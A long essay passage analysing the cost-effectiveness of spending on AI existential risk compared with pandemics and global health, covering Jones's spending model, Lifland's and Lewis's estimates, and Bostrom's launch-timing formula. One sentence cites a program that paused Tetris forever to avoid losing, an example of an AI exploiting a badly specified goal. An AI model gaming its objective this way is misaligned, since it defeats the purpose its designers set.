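Almost all the money in the package is for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley point out that pandemics no worse than COVID-19 would justify this part. A government could therefore accept their argument, spend $300 billion on vaccines and wastewater monitoring, and spend nothing on AI risk. To find out whether spending on AI risk also passes the test, we have to assess it separately.

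On the cautious assumptions, lowering the risk by one in a thousand is worth $646 billion. To pay for itself, each $1 billion spent must then lower the risk by about one in 650,000, and the $10 billion for AI must lower it by about one in 65,000. How hard this is depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe in the decade | Share of that risk the $10 billion must remove |
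|---|---|
| 1.05% (Ord's 10% a century) | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 15% |
| 0.001% | impossible |

On Ord's estimate, the programme has to prevent only about one AI catastrophe in 680 to pass the test. If the risk is a hundred times smaller, it has to prevent about one in seven. Disputes over the probability therefore matter less here than they did for the claim that AI is a young person's most likely cause of death. Even a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% a decade could accept the spending if she thought research could remove a sixtieth of that risk.

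The effect of spending $10 billion is much harder to estimate. Shulman and Thornley don't give a separate figure for AI. If every dollar in the package bought the same cut in risk, the AI work would be worth about $20 billion, twice its cost. If the package instead cut each danger in proportion to its share of the total risk, the AI work would be worth about $360 billion. Shulman and Thornley give no grounds for judging which assumption is closer to the truth.

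There is some record of what vaccines and protective equipment do in pandemics, but nobody has yet prevented an AI catastrophe or compared otherwise similar worlds with and without a research programme. The paper's examples of systems that exploit badly specified goals, such as a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, support the claim that there is a problem, but they are not evidence that $10 billion would solve part of it. Safety research can also backfire, and a programme that *raised* the risk by one in 65,000 would do $10 billion worth of harm on top of its cost.

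Early spending is the most likely to pass the test. Shulman and Thornley put existing spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, so the most promising projects may still lack money. A commenter under Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) guesses that after the first $1 billion spent on existential risk, further money does 10 to 100 times less good. If the first billion spent on AI lowered the risk by one in 10,000, it would be worth about $65 billion. The next billion would still be worth $6.5 billion if it were 10 times less effective. If it were 100 times less effective, it would be worth $650 million, which is less than it cost, and a government applying the test would not spend it.

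In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, Toby Ord argued that officials should judge each part of a package separately, because if the average dollar only just passes the test, many of the later dollars will fail. If the first $100 billion produced three quarters of the benefit, for example, the remaining $300 billion would buy only about $160 billion worth of safety. He also said that officials dislike basing large budgets on educated guesses. He guessed that a package justified by a cost-benefit test would have to be considerably more modest.

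Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis should look at each part. He replied that every measure might pass under more reasonable assumptions, and that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is true, but critics dispute whether these estimates are unbiased.

These sums cover research, not restrictions on AI. If a government slowed AI down, it would also have to count the medicines and income that people would get later or not at all. Those losses could easily exceed $10 billion, so the case for a research budget does not also justify a ban.

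### Other countries and later years

Ord's other objection was that the calculation works best for the United States. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and he thought its government valued a life at about a fifth as much. On those figures, Britain would get a twenty-fifth of the benefit from buying the same package, and even the favourable ratio of 20 to 1 would fall to 0.8 to 1. The $10 billion for AI could pass the test in Britain only if it lowered the risk by about one in 2,600, instead of one in 65,000.

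This happens because each government counts only its own citizens, even though preventing a global catastrophe saves people everywhere. Shulman and Thornley think foreign lives should count for something, and note that the Biden administration counted harm abroad when it valued damage from carbon emissions. If a government valued each of eight billion foreigners' lives at $1 million, the 0.1-point cut would be worth about $2.3 trillion more, several times its value to Americans alone.

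A group of countries could get the same result by sharing the cost. Ord replied that countries are notoriously bad at reaching such agreements, even when all would gain. Thornley mentioned the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, it succeeded partly because the United States stood to gain from acting alone and would gain even more if others joined. The small AI budget might fit this pattern, but the full package fits it less well because most countries would lose by paying for it alone.

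Discounting makes a large difference too. Officials reduce the value of later benefits because money spent now could earn a return elsewhere, and because people prefer benefits sooner. Shulman and Thornley assume a ten-year delay. The table shows how their $1.27 trillion figure changes with longer delays, keeping the population and the value of a life fixed.

| Delay before the benefit | At 3% a year | At 7% a year |
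|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $945 billion | $646 billion |
| 25 years | $607 billion | $234 billion |
| 50 years | $290 billion | $43 billion |
| 100 years | $66 billion | $1.5 billion |

At a 7% discount rate, preventing a death a century from now is worth less than one eight-hundredth of preventing one today. A government that uses this rate still counts future generations, but it gives the later ones almost no weight. Like the rest of the near-term argument, the test therefore favours action only if the danger is fairly near. A longtermist would object that a death is just as bad if it happens later, and many economists would agree but still discount money.

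### How much would Jones spend?

While Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular package is worth its price, the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much spending would be best overall in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts by valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, an average American should be willing to give up $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the $85,000 the country produces per person each year. If the danger lies within the next two decades, the sum comes to roughly 5% of national income a year.

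This is the most that removing the *whole* risk could be worth. It is also a much larger change than the ones economists usually study, and plenty of Americans could not find $100,000. To work out how much a country should actually spend, one needs to know how far the risk falls as spending rises. In Jones's model, a country that has spent *g* years' worth of national income faces a remaining risk of

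δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^g].

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody does anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that a full year's income would remove. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1% within ten years, and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending an entire year's income would thus bring the risk down from 1% to 0.75%. Future generations have no value in this version, and Jones takes it for granted that AI will be developed. (Jones treats the choice between growth and extinction in a separate model.)

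Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of its income on AI safety every year for ten years. Because nobody knows the right inputs, he also ran the model ten million times with different ones, such as starting risks anywhere from zero to 2%. The recommended level of spending averaged 8.1% of income a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. When he added a modest concern for future people to the baseline, equivalent to one more generation the size of the present one, the recommended level rose from 15.8% to 29.5%.

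These results do not fit the value of life Jones assumes. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years comes to 1.58 years' income, or about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The country would therefore be paying about four times what the added safety is worth. In the March 2025 draft, Jones seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year periods, which makes the benefit look about ten times too large. The ten million runs use the same equation.

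With the units matched, the baseline supports no spending. The first $10 billion would lower the risk by only about one in 840,000, preventing some 400 expected deaths, worth about $4 billion. That is roughly a thirteenth of what the AI programme needs to pass Shulman and Thornley's test. This is mainly because the first dollar in Jones's formula reduces risk hardly more than the billionth, which rules out cheap early measures. If good projects lack funding, as Shulman and Thornley believe, a country should fund those and spend well under 15.8%.

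Jones's comparison with COVID-19 is more intuitive. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's income to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. But people could see the virus spreading and knew that staying at home would slow it. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount, and he told Stanford's business school that he could not say exactly what the right number for AI was (Gilson 2026). His starting point still supports the weaker conclusion that a government spending almost nothing on a 1% risk of everyone dying should have strong reasons to think money won't help.

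### Does longtermism ask too much of a democracy?

Some longtermists would say these calculations leave out most of what is at stake. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government has to leave it out, because the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots". That argument supports more spending on safety, but it also supports far more than citizens would accept.

If officials expected a hundred trillion people to live after us and valued each of those lives at $7 million, the same as a life today, cutting extinction risk by one in a million would be worth $700 trillion before discounting. If they counted only living Americans, the same cut would be worth about $2.3 billion. A government that used the larger figure would almost never find a safety measure too expensive.

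Shulman and Thornley say the government might then pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train all their lives to restart civilization. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Shulman and Thornley call such a programme democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it going.

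Ord disagreed that longtermism leads to such extreme demands on people today. Someone can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits to what the state may demand from some people to benefit others. We already think this about foreigners. Their lives matter as much as ours, but few of us would accept ruinous taxes to help them. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that the world raise its spending on reducing existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1% of its income. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the United States about 0.2% of its income a year.

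He also disliked the word "unacceptable", arguing that elected leaders may appeal to ideals as well as interests, and that people admire those who led the public towards ending slavery. Thornley answered that he objected to governments imposing heavy costs their citizens were unwilling to bear, not to anyone making the case for future people. He conceded that some longtermist arguments do not overshoot, but said an official can't use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove for each $1 billion it costs.

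Ord is right that longtermists can avoid the extreme conclusion, but they do it by adding limits that do not come from the value of the future, and someone still has to set those limits. On cautious assumptions, cost-benefit analysis sets the minimum risk reduction at about one in 650,000 for each $1 billion spent. This treats what people now pay for safety as the right standard.

Shulman and Thornley claim that longtermists would lose little by accepting this standard, because the best measures for protecting the long-term future are mostly ones that save lives soon. Each further measure also has less risk left to remove. In their illustration, engineered germs pose a 1% existential risk. Safer research alone would halve it to 0.5%, but would remove only 0.25 points if the wastewater network had already halved the risk. A strong longtermist need not be satisfied with that, because if the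 future is as valuable as she thinks, removing another 0.25 points is also worth a great deal.

Shulman and Thornley also think longtermists can help persuade governments to act, which the test can't do by itself. Few people will spend years persuading a legislature because of the free-rider problem, and preventing rare disasters seldom wins votes. Longtermists also care about future people, so they have a reason to take on the work. In return, Shulman and Thornley want them to promise not to use political influence to push governments beyond what citizens are willing to pay for.

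### Refuges

A cost-benefit test that counts only near-term deaths would reject some projects that longtermists value highly. Shulman and Thornley call these projects pure longtermist goods, because they do little for people alive today but improve humanity's prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a large shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. It would save perhaps a few thousand people out of eight billion, which is a poor return on a billion dollars, but those survivors might prevent human extinction.

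They propose that governments fund such projects as far as citizens are willing to pay out of moral conviction. American officials have occasionally counted this kind of willingness to pay. The Justice Department once argued that a rule on wheelchair access would be worth its cost even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies for it. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year towards refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

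Longtermists may try to raise that $5 by persuasion. The experiments on Parfit's comparison give them some hope, though people who rank preventing extinction below most other issues might not pay much. Refuges are also better suited to a pandemic or a nuclear winter than to AI, because an AI system capable of killing everyone else might well search for survivors and find the shelter.

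## Does AI risk come first among ways to help people alive today?

Shulman and Thornley's test shows only whether a government's spending is worth the price. Whether AI risk comes first depends on whether a donor would save more people by paying for AI research than by spending the same money on alternatives such as mosquito nets. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the American government should pay up to about $650 million to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by one in a million. A donor who wants to save as many living people as possible should pay only about a twentieth of that for the same reduction.

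The lower figure comes from Alexander's calculation in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He put the cost of saving 7,000 lives, the number such a cut would save in expectation, at about $30 million. The cost per life has barely changed since 2022. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), the average cost of saving a life through its four recommended programmes between 2022 and 2024 ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for bed nets. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026), the grantmaker funded by Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, announced a $276 million joint grant with GiveWell for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million cut would now save 8,000 lives in expectation, and saving that many at $4,100 each would cost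 about $33 million.

People often confuse the government's standard for spending to save lives with the donor's. A commenter under *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) notes that an official value of $10 million per life is 2,000 times what GiveWell's charities need to save one. But preventing extinction also saves about 24 foreigners for every American, which closes most of that gap. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, which builds on Jones's model, separates the two standards by arguing that governments should spend far more, while committed altruists should fund whatever saves lives most cheaply.

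### Lewis's estimate

The doctor Gregory Lewis was probably the first to estimate the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction risk for people who see no value in adding future lives, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He started with 7.6 billion people, whose average age was 38 and whose life expectancy was 70.5. If they all died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century, spread evenly, which is one in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion in a given year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million.

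Multiplying these figures gives 247,000 years of life for $1 billion, or about $4,000 per year of life. Lewis used a range of values for his inputs and got a higher average benefit of around 330,000 years, which implies a cost of about $3,000 per year of life. But he reports a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200, about three times that cost.

The mean is higher because it averages many ratios instead of dividing one average by another. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 60,000 years of life or 600,000. The average benefit is 330,000 years, as in Lewis's model. A year of life costs about $16,700 in the bad case and $1,700 in the good case, for an average of $9,200. The bad case raises this average sharply even though it is no more likely than the good one.

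A donor who wants to save as many years of life as possible should use the $3,000 figure. If she funded ten such projects, she would spend $10 billion and could expect to save 3.3 million years of life. By using the mean, Lewis made preventing extinction look about three times as expensive as it should for this purpose. Saving years of life through global health is still far cheaper. A $4,500 donation that saves a child may add 60 years of life, at a cost of $75 a year.

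Lewis concluded that, on a person-affecting view, preventing extinction was a good use of money compared with what rich countries pay for extra health care, but was unlikely to be the best use. He allowed that someone who thought the risk unusually high or easy to reduce might disagree, and AI could fit that description. If AI alone has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, and Lewis's other figures stay the same, the cost falls to $300 per year of life. Even then, the money would have to reduce the risk at least four times as effectively as he assumed for AI research to beat bed nets.

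### Lifland's table

In August 2022 Eli Lifland did a similar calculation for AI alone and got a far more favourable answer. He used an estimate made several years earlier by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland assumed that the spending would have to last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion, and that it would remove a hundredth of the risk. He used Ord's 10% for the risk itself, so the reduction would be 0.1 percentage points, or eight million lives in a population of eight billion. That works out to $375 per life saved.

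Each of these inputs could easily be different. If 80,000 Hours meant a whole percentage point, saving a life costs $37.50. If the spending has to last only ten years, the cost is $125. If half of Ord's 10% comes from catastrophes that kill few people, the cost is $750. Lifland thought the 80,000 Hours figure was, if anything, too optimistic. He also distrusted the higher estimates he heard from people in the field, because believing their work achieves a lot helps them stay motivated.

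The table ranks his estimates and adds two rows for cases where AI work is ten or a hundred times less effective than he assumed.

| Intervention | Cost per life saved, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI risk (Lifland's estimate) | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| AI risk, if work is 10 times less effective | $3,750 |
| Global health | $4,500 |
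| AI risk, if work is 100 times less effective | $37,500 |

If AI work is ten times less effective than assumed, it falls from first to fourth of the five causes, slightly ahead of global health. If it is a hundred times less effective, it comes last, and a donor could save eight people with bed nets for the price of saving one from AI.

The figures in the other rows are no more certain. Lifland's figure for animals relies on a rough estimate that animal charities do ten times as much good as GiveWell's charities, and that estimate depends on how many chickens matter as much as one person. For biological risk, he started from a published estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk, which works out to $104,000 per life. He divided this by about a hundred because the estimate's authors had called it conservative and because work against the worst pandemics also helps against lesser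 ones.

For nuclear war, he assumed a 40% chance of a war that would kill five billion people, and that $25 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. He said this was as tractable as biological risk, but his $1,000 figure for biology implies that removing a hundredth of the risk would cost only about $2.4 billion. At that price, preventing nuclear war would cost $120 per life saved and would replace AI at the top of the table.

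Lifland warned that many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and concluded that the causes came out roughly level. The table can't support a stronger conclusion. On these estimates, AI is a serious candidate for first place among ways to help people alive today, along with at least three other causes.

Lifland also questioned Alexander's claim that $30 million would probably buy much more than a one-in-a-million cut in the risk. At that rate, a cut of 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion. People were then discussing a fund that would aim to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for such a cut, and Lifland thought the threefold difference from the top of that range was well within the margin of error. His original table included the range as an estimate for existential risk in general, but a commenter objected that the price a fund hopes to pay is no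 evidence that anyone can deliver the cut at that price. Alexander had added that nobody can reliably calculate such small chances. Lifland replied that we have to act on them anyway, since a day's work by an average safety researcher presumably changes the risk by less than one in a million.

Lewis and Lifland both counted only people now alive. Dividing Lewis's cost by the lives saved gives about $98,000 per life, roughly 260 times Lifland's figure for AI. Two factual assumptions explain nearly all of the difference. Lifland assumed that the risk was ten times as high and that removing a hundredth of it would cost $3 billion, while Lewis assumed a cost of $1 billion a year for a century. So two people can agree about future generations and still disagree about whether to fund AI research or bed nets.

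### What the next billion dollars would buy

80,000 Hours also made its estimate when the field was much smaller. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. The funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. Many of these figures are guesses, and the bulletin counts some of the money twice. 80,000 Hours considered an extra $100 million a year, which is less than a single funder now adds in a year.

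Individual grants have grown too. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports that its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Much more funding may follow. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) starts from an estimate that philanthropists could soon have around $370 billion to give across all causes, and asks how much of it AI safety could use well.

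The cheapest and most promising projects usually get money first, so later donations tend to achieve less. The commenter under Lifland's post who expected returns to fall by a factor of 10 to 100 suggested that removing the first percentage point of existential risk might cost $10 billion and save about 20 times as many lives per dollar as GiveWell's charities. Removing the next might cost more than $100 billion and save less than twice as many lives per dollar as those charities. Lifland doubted that the early money had been so effective, because AI safety had no settled theory to build on and some past work might have made things worse. Someone who replied to him guessed that each doubling of total spending would achieve about as much as the one before.

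In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, the student Hazem (2026) assumes that each doubling of total research effort removes 5% of the remaining risk, though he says nobody has ever measured this. Philanthropists will have spent perhaps $3 billion on AI safety by the end of 2026. If we treat money as a measure of effort, the next billion takes the total from $3 billion to $4 billion, which is about 0.4 of a doubling and removes about 2% of the risk. The table shows the resulting cost per life saved, counting only the eight billion people now alive.

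| Chance that AI kills everyone, before the extra spending | After $3 billion | After $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 | $520 |
| 1% | $590 | $5,200 |
| 0.1% | $5,900 | $52,000 |

Bed nets save a life for $4,100, which is more than every figure for AI research in the top row. If the risk is 1%, AI research is cheaper per life saved until the field has spent about $24 billion, which would take around 12 years at the 2026 rate. If the risk is 0.1%, AI research stopped being cheaper at about $2.4 billion, so the next donation would save more lives if it went to bed nets. But if each doubling of spending removes only half a percent of the risk, the first figure in the 1% row rises to $6,000, and bed nets are cheaper there too.

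In Hazem's own calculator, correcting a factual input can change the result more than deciding whether to count future people. He assumes about 90 billion people are at stake, most of them not yet born, and concludes that a new safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year. Counting only people now alive lowers that to about $450,000. But he also used a 0.75% chance of catastrophe and credited it to a group of forecasters who had said 25%. Correcting this raises the result by a factor of 33, far more than leaving out future people lowers it. He has since warned readers that other inputs may be wrong too.

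Returns are falling in global health as well. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its planned donations to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, GiveWell now funds projects that do at least six times as much good as its benchmark, down from eight, so its weakest grants can cost a third more for the same benefit. A large donor may therefore do best by funding both causes until the last dollar in each does equal good. Which cause comes first then depends on where the next dollar would do more good, and that can change from year to year.

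GiveWell's estimates also rest on many high-quality studies of nets and malaria medicine, while the figures for AI research are educated guesses. The highest figure on a list of rough estimates is likely to be an overestimate. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker, explained in the comments on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025) that AI safety has no evaluator like GiveWell because each estimate goes out of date quickly. Lines of research go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an organization that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election.

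Newer models are designed to include the chance that a project fails or does harm. A commenter under Hazem's post cites one from the research group Rethink Priorities. Its default settings give a small AI alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it does have one, a 70% chance of helping. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of doing good and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. If the two effects are equally large, the project is worth funding in expectation, but a donor who particularly dislikes doing harm may still prefer bed nets.

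In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides donations between global health, animals and catastrophic risks, using explicit assumptions about moral weights, the timing of benefits and attitudes to risk. The organization argues that projects within one cause vary dramatically in how much they achieve, and that donors should judge each on its own merits. A donor who follows that advice can reasonably think that the best AI project does more good than bed nets but that the average one doesn't.

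### People who die, or are born, before the danger comes

Lifland multiplied a century's worth of risk by today's population. Another commenter objected that many people now alive will die before the catastrophe comes, and that the rest will have fewer years left to lose. A woman who can expect to live another 40 years would lose all 40 if the catastrophe came tomorrow. If it is equally likely to come at any time in the next hundred years, there is a 40% chance that it comes while she is alive, and she would then lose 20 years on average. Her expected loss is therefore 8 years, a fifth of the loss implied by Lifland's calculation. With this adjustment, Lifland's $375 becomes nearly $1,900.

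If the danger falls within the next 25 years, her average loss is 27.5 years, and the $375 rises only to about $550. So for someone who cares only about people now alive, the ranking depends on how soon the danger comes as well as how large the risk is. Lewis similarly noted that, on such a view, $1 billion spent in 2028 would be worth less than $1 billion spent in 2018.

The objection applies to other causes too. The nets in the Congo grant will reach families between 2027 and 2029, and most of the people they save will be under five. Many of those children had not been born when Coefficient Giving announced the grant. Farmed chickens live from 40 days to two years, so a campaign for better cages mostly helps birds that have not yet hatched. If only those alive on the day of the donation counted, a student would have less reason to spend four years on a degree to give to a malaria charity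 afterwards.

Few people would accept this. A more natural version of the person-affecting view, which Lewis also describes, counts everyone who will exist whatever we do. On that version, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is wrong because it will kill people, even though none of them is alive yet. The population at risk then stays at around eight billion throughout the century, which makes the objection much weaker. It still has some force because the world's population is getting older, so each person would lose fewer years.

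### Is the agreement suspicious?

Lifland began his calculation because the near-term argument seemed too convenient. It apparently meant that people should work on AI whether they valued future people as much as present ones or not at all. Lewis had written four years earlier that we should be suspicious if preventing extinction turned out to be the most cost-effective cause on a person-affecting view.

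Suppose a hundred trillion people are still to come. A longtermist then counts extinction as about 12,500 times worse than the deaths of the eight billion people alive today. If she stops counting future people, the value of work against extinction falls by that factor, while the value of bed nets barely changes. AI research still ranks above bed nets only if she originally rated it more than 12,500 times as good. That is possible, but it would be surprising to find without having looked for it. Most people who made the near-term argument had already decided to work on AI, which gave them an obvious motive not to look very hard.

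It isn't suspicious that both views rate AI risk highly, since they agree that the death of everyone alive would be terrible. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* argues that people don't need longtermism to consider existential risk *a* top priority. The estimates above support that, but not the claim that it is *the* top priority on every view. Suspicion is only a reason to check the calculation. Lifland did so and found the causes roughly level, which fits the suspicion.

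In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill doubted that the two views agreed even then, and called any agreement "a very fragile state of affairs" that could end as more money went into reducing existential risk. Annual spending on AI safety has since risen sharply. If the returns on further spending have fallen as far as some fear, a donor who counts only the living should already be moving to another cause, while a longtermist should keep giving to AI safety.

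Fairly limited concern for future people would be enough to keep that donor funding AI work. In the most pessimistic row of Lifland's table, AI research costs $37,500 per life saved, about eight times as much as global health. Counting 59 billion future people as well would make up the difference, and roughly that many will be born in the next 450 years if births continue at the current 132 million a year. So a donor who cares about everyone born in the next few centuries could put AI first even on pessimistic assumptions, without counting trillions of future people.

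### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied to Lifland in the comments by asking who would use such a table. He wrote that if you ask an ordinary person whether she would rather stop herself and everyone she loves from dying or give chickens bigger cages, her answer will not depend on a calculation of healthy years of life. He is surely right, but she doesn't face that choice. Her donation might lower the risk by one in a billion, or it might give several hundred hens better cages, and she may want to see the numbers once someone describes the options accurately.

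He noted that the effective altruism movement didn't follow such a table either, since at the time it spent more on global health than on AI and animals combined. He had suggested in his original post that such donors usually fund other causes to balance several moral views, rather than because of a calculation. Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026, with about $1 billion for AI safety and $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, fit that explanation, and they also fit the idea of funding each cause until its returns fall.

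Alexander's third point is harder to answer. If AI killed everyone, it would presumably also end factory farming and the suffering it causes tens of billions of animals a year. Lifland's table includes animals in only one row. Including them in every row could make human extinction look far less bad, or even good, which few people would accept. Alexander thought there were perhaps a dozen such awkward questions, and the value of future people was only one of them.

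He added that his own view comes from a sense that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland thought the original pitch should have included this. It is a good reason to put AI first, but it is separate from the near-term argument, which counts only the deaths.

### Does the priority claim need effective altruism?

People can worry about AI without ranking it against other problems, just as someone who smells gas in her kitchen can worry about a leak without comparing it with malaria. But the claim that AI risk comes first among ways to help people alive today is a ranking, so anyone who defends it needs effective altruism's method or something close to it. Nearly every number in this dispute comes from people who use that method, and even someone who had never heard of the movement would soon need something like GiveWell's estimates.

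But Claire Zabel (2023) argued in *EA and Longtermism* that not everyone who works on AI risk needs the method. At the time, she led a team at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that recruited people through longtermism and effective altruism. She proposed that recruiters emphasize the danger itself more and the two philosophies less, because she suspected that many capable people found the philosophy too abstract or too utilitarian, or just disliked the style. She wrote that if her colleagues lost their memories and then learned that the risks were close, they would be unlikely to invent effective altruism as the best way to get help.

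Zabel also observed that people with no interest in effective altruism do much of the valuable work in global health and animal welfare, and she expected the same to be possible for AI. But when she first wrote the memo in 2022, she knew relatively few people working full time on AI or biological risk who had come because of the danger alone, though she thought this was already less true by 2023. A surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism. That proves little about whether the movement is needed, because recruiters had mainly used its ideas for most of the previous decade.

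Zabel's argument is about who can do the work, and it doesn't show that anyone can know the work comes first without comparing it with other work. She herself came to AI through effective altruism, and she accepted that an effective altruist and someone who wants to avoid being killed by AI could end up with different priorities. If the welfare of conscious computer programs turned out to matter more than controlling dangerous ones, the effective altruist would have a reason to switch, but the other person would not.

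Nanda raised the same problem about his own proposal. He worried that a movement might lose cause neutrality, the willingness to work on whichever problem offers the most good. He imagined an early version of effective altruism that recruited people to fight global poverty, which might have done excellent work and never noticed AI. A commenter under Zabel's post drew the same lesson from history. Another argued that people who look for the best cause will take AI seriously for as long as it is the best, but people who start from AI may never look for anything else. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, thought the movement was already making this trade-off. He listed several organizations that had begun to talk about catastrophic risks instead of longtermism, including Zabel's own team, which had changed its name. He expected the change to bring in more money but weaken the community's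 habits of reasoning.

Whether someone needs to compare AI risk with other causes depends on their role. An engineer who tests AI systems doesn't need to know how her work compares with vitamin A supplements. The people who decide where the next billion dollars goes do, because if they knew only that AI might kill everyone, they couldn't tell when the field had spent so much that more money would save more lives if spent on bed nets.

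## Would people who count only the living want AI built faster?

If a sufficiently capable AI could cure cancer or slow ageing, some people it might have saved will die during each year of delay. Anyone who counts only the living has to weigh those deaths against the danger of going too fast when deciding how quickly to build AI. A donor choosing between AI research and bed nets can mostly ignore AI's potential benefits, because neither donation does much to change when they arrive.

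William MacAskill warned in 2022 that the near-term argument could backfire. In his reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, he imagined people with no interest in future generations who learn how much AI could do for them, up to "a digital immortality of bliss". If they think the danger is small by comparison, they become accelerationists, people who want AI developed faster. He said this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

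Nick Bostrom had made the underlying point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to one of its chapters, he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad from an impersonal point of view, which counts everyone who might ever live. Machine intelligence would arrive sooner, when people would probably understand it less well. The person-affecting view favours speed, because people alive today will probably die within a century unless advanced technology saves them.

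### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how quickly the person-affecting view would favour building superintelligence. He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since all of us are going to die anyway.

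He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a risk of death that rises every day. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Whether and when the patient should have it depends on how he feels about risk, how much he values later years and whether a better surgeon may become available.

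The simplest model in the paper compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that risk would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

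Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives the average person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, so it beats never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, people would have 60 years left instead of 1,400, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would rise to 67%.

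By this test, even small medical gains justify a modest risk. A 10% chance of everyone dying would be worth taking for an extra four and a half years of life each, and a 1% chance for an extra five months. But the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it is artificial. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

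### How long should they wait?

If safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, people have a reason to wait, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. They also risk dying before the launch. Bostrom gives everyone a constant death rate of one in 40 a year before the launch, or 2.5%, and one in 1,400 after a successful one. He also assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk every year. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is then

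t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk if AI were launched today, m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch, and r is the speed of safety progress. If each year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, r is 0.105. If the formula gives zero or less, people should launch at once.

Suppose launching AI today carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by five percentage points, while the average person has only a 2.5% chance of dying in the meantime, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. In this model, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by just under two points, but the deaths during that year would cancel the gain.

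Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If the risk starts at 80%, the best delay is about 14 years when safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, but under two years when it removes 90%. With no safety progress, launching immediately is best, because waiting doesn't lower the risk.

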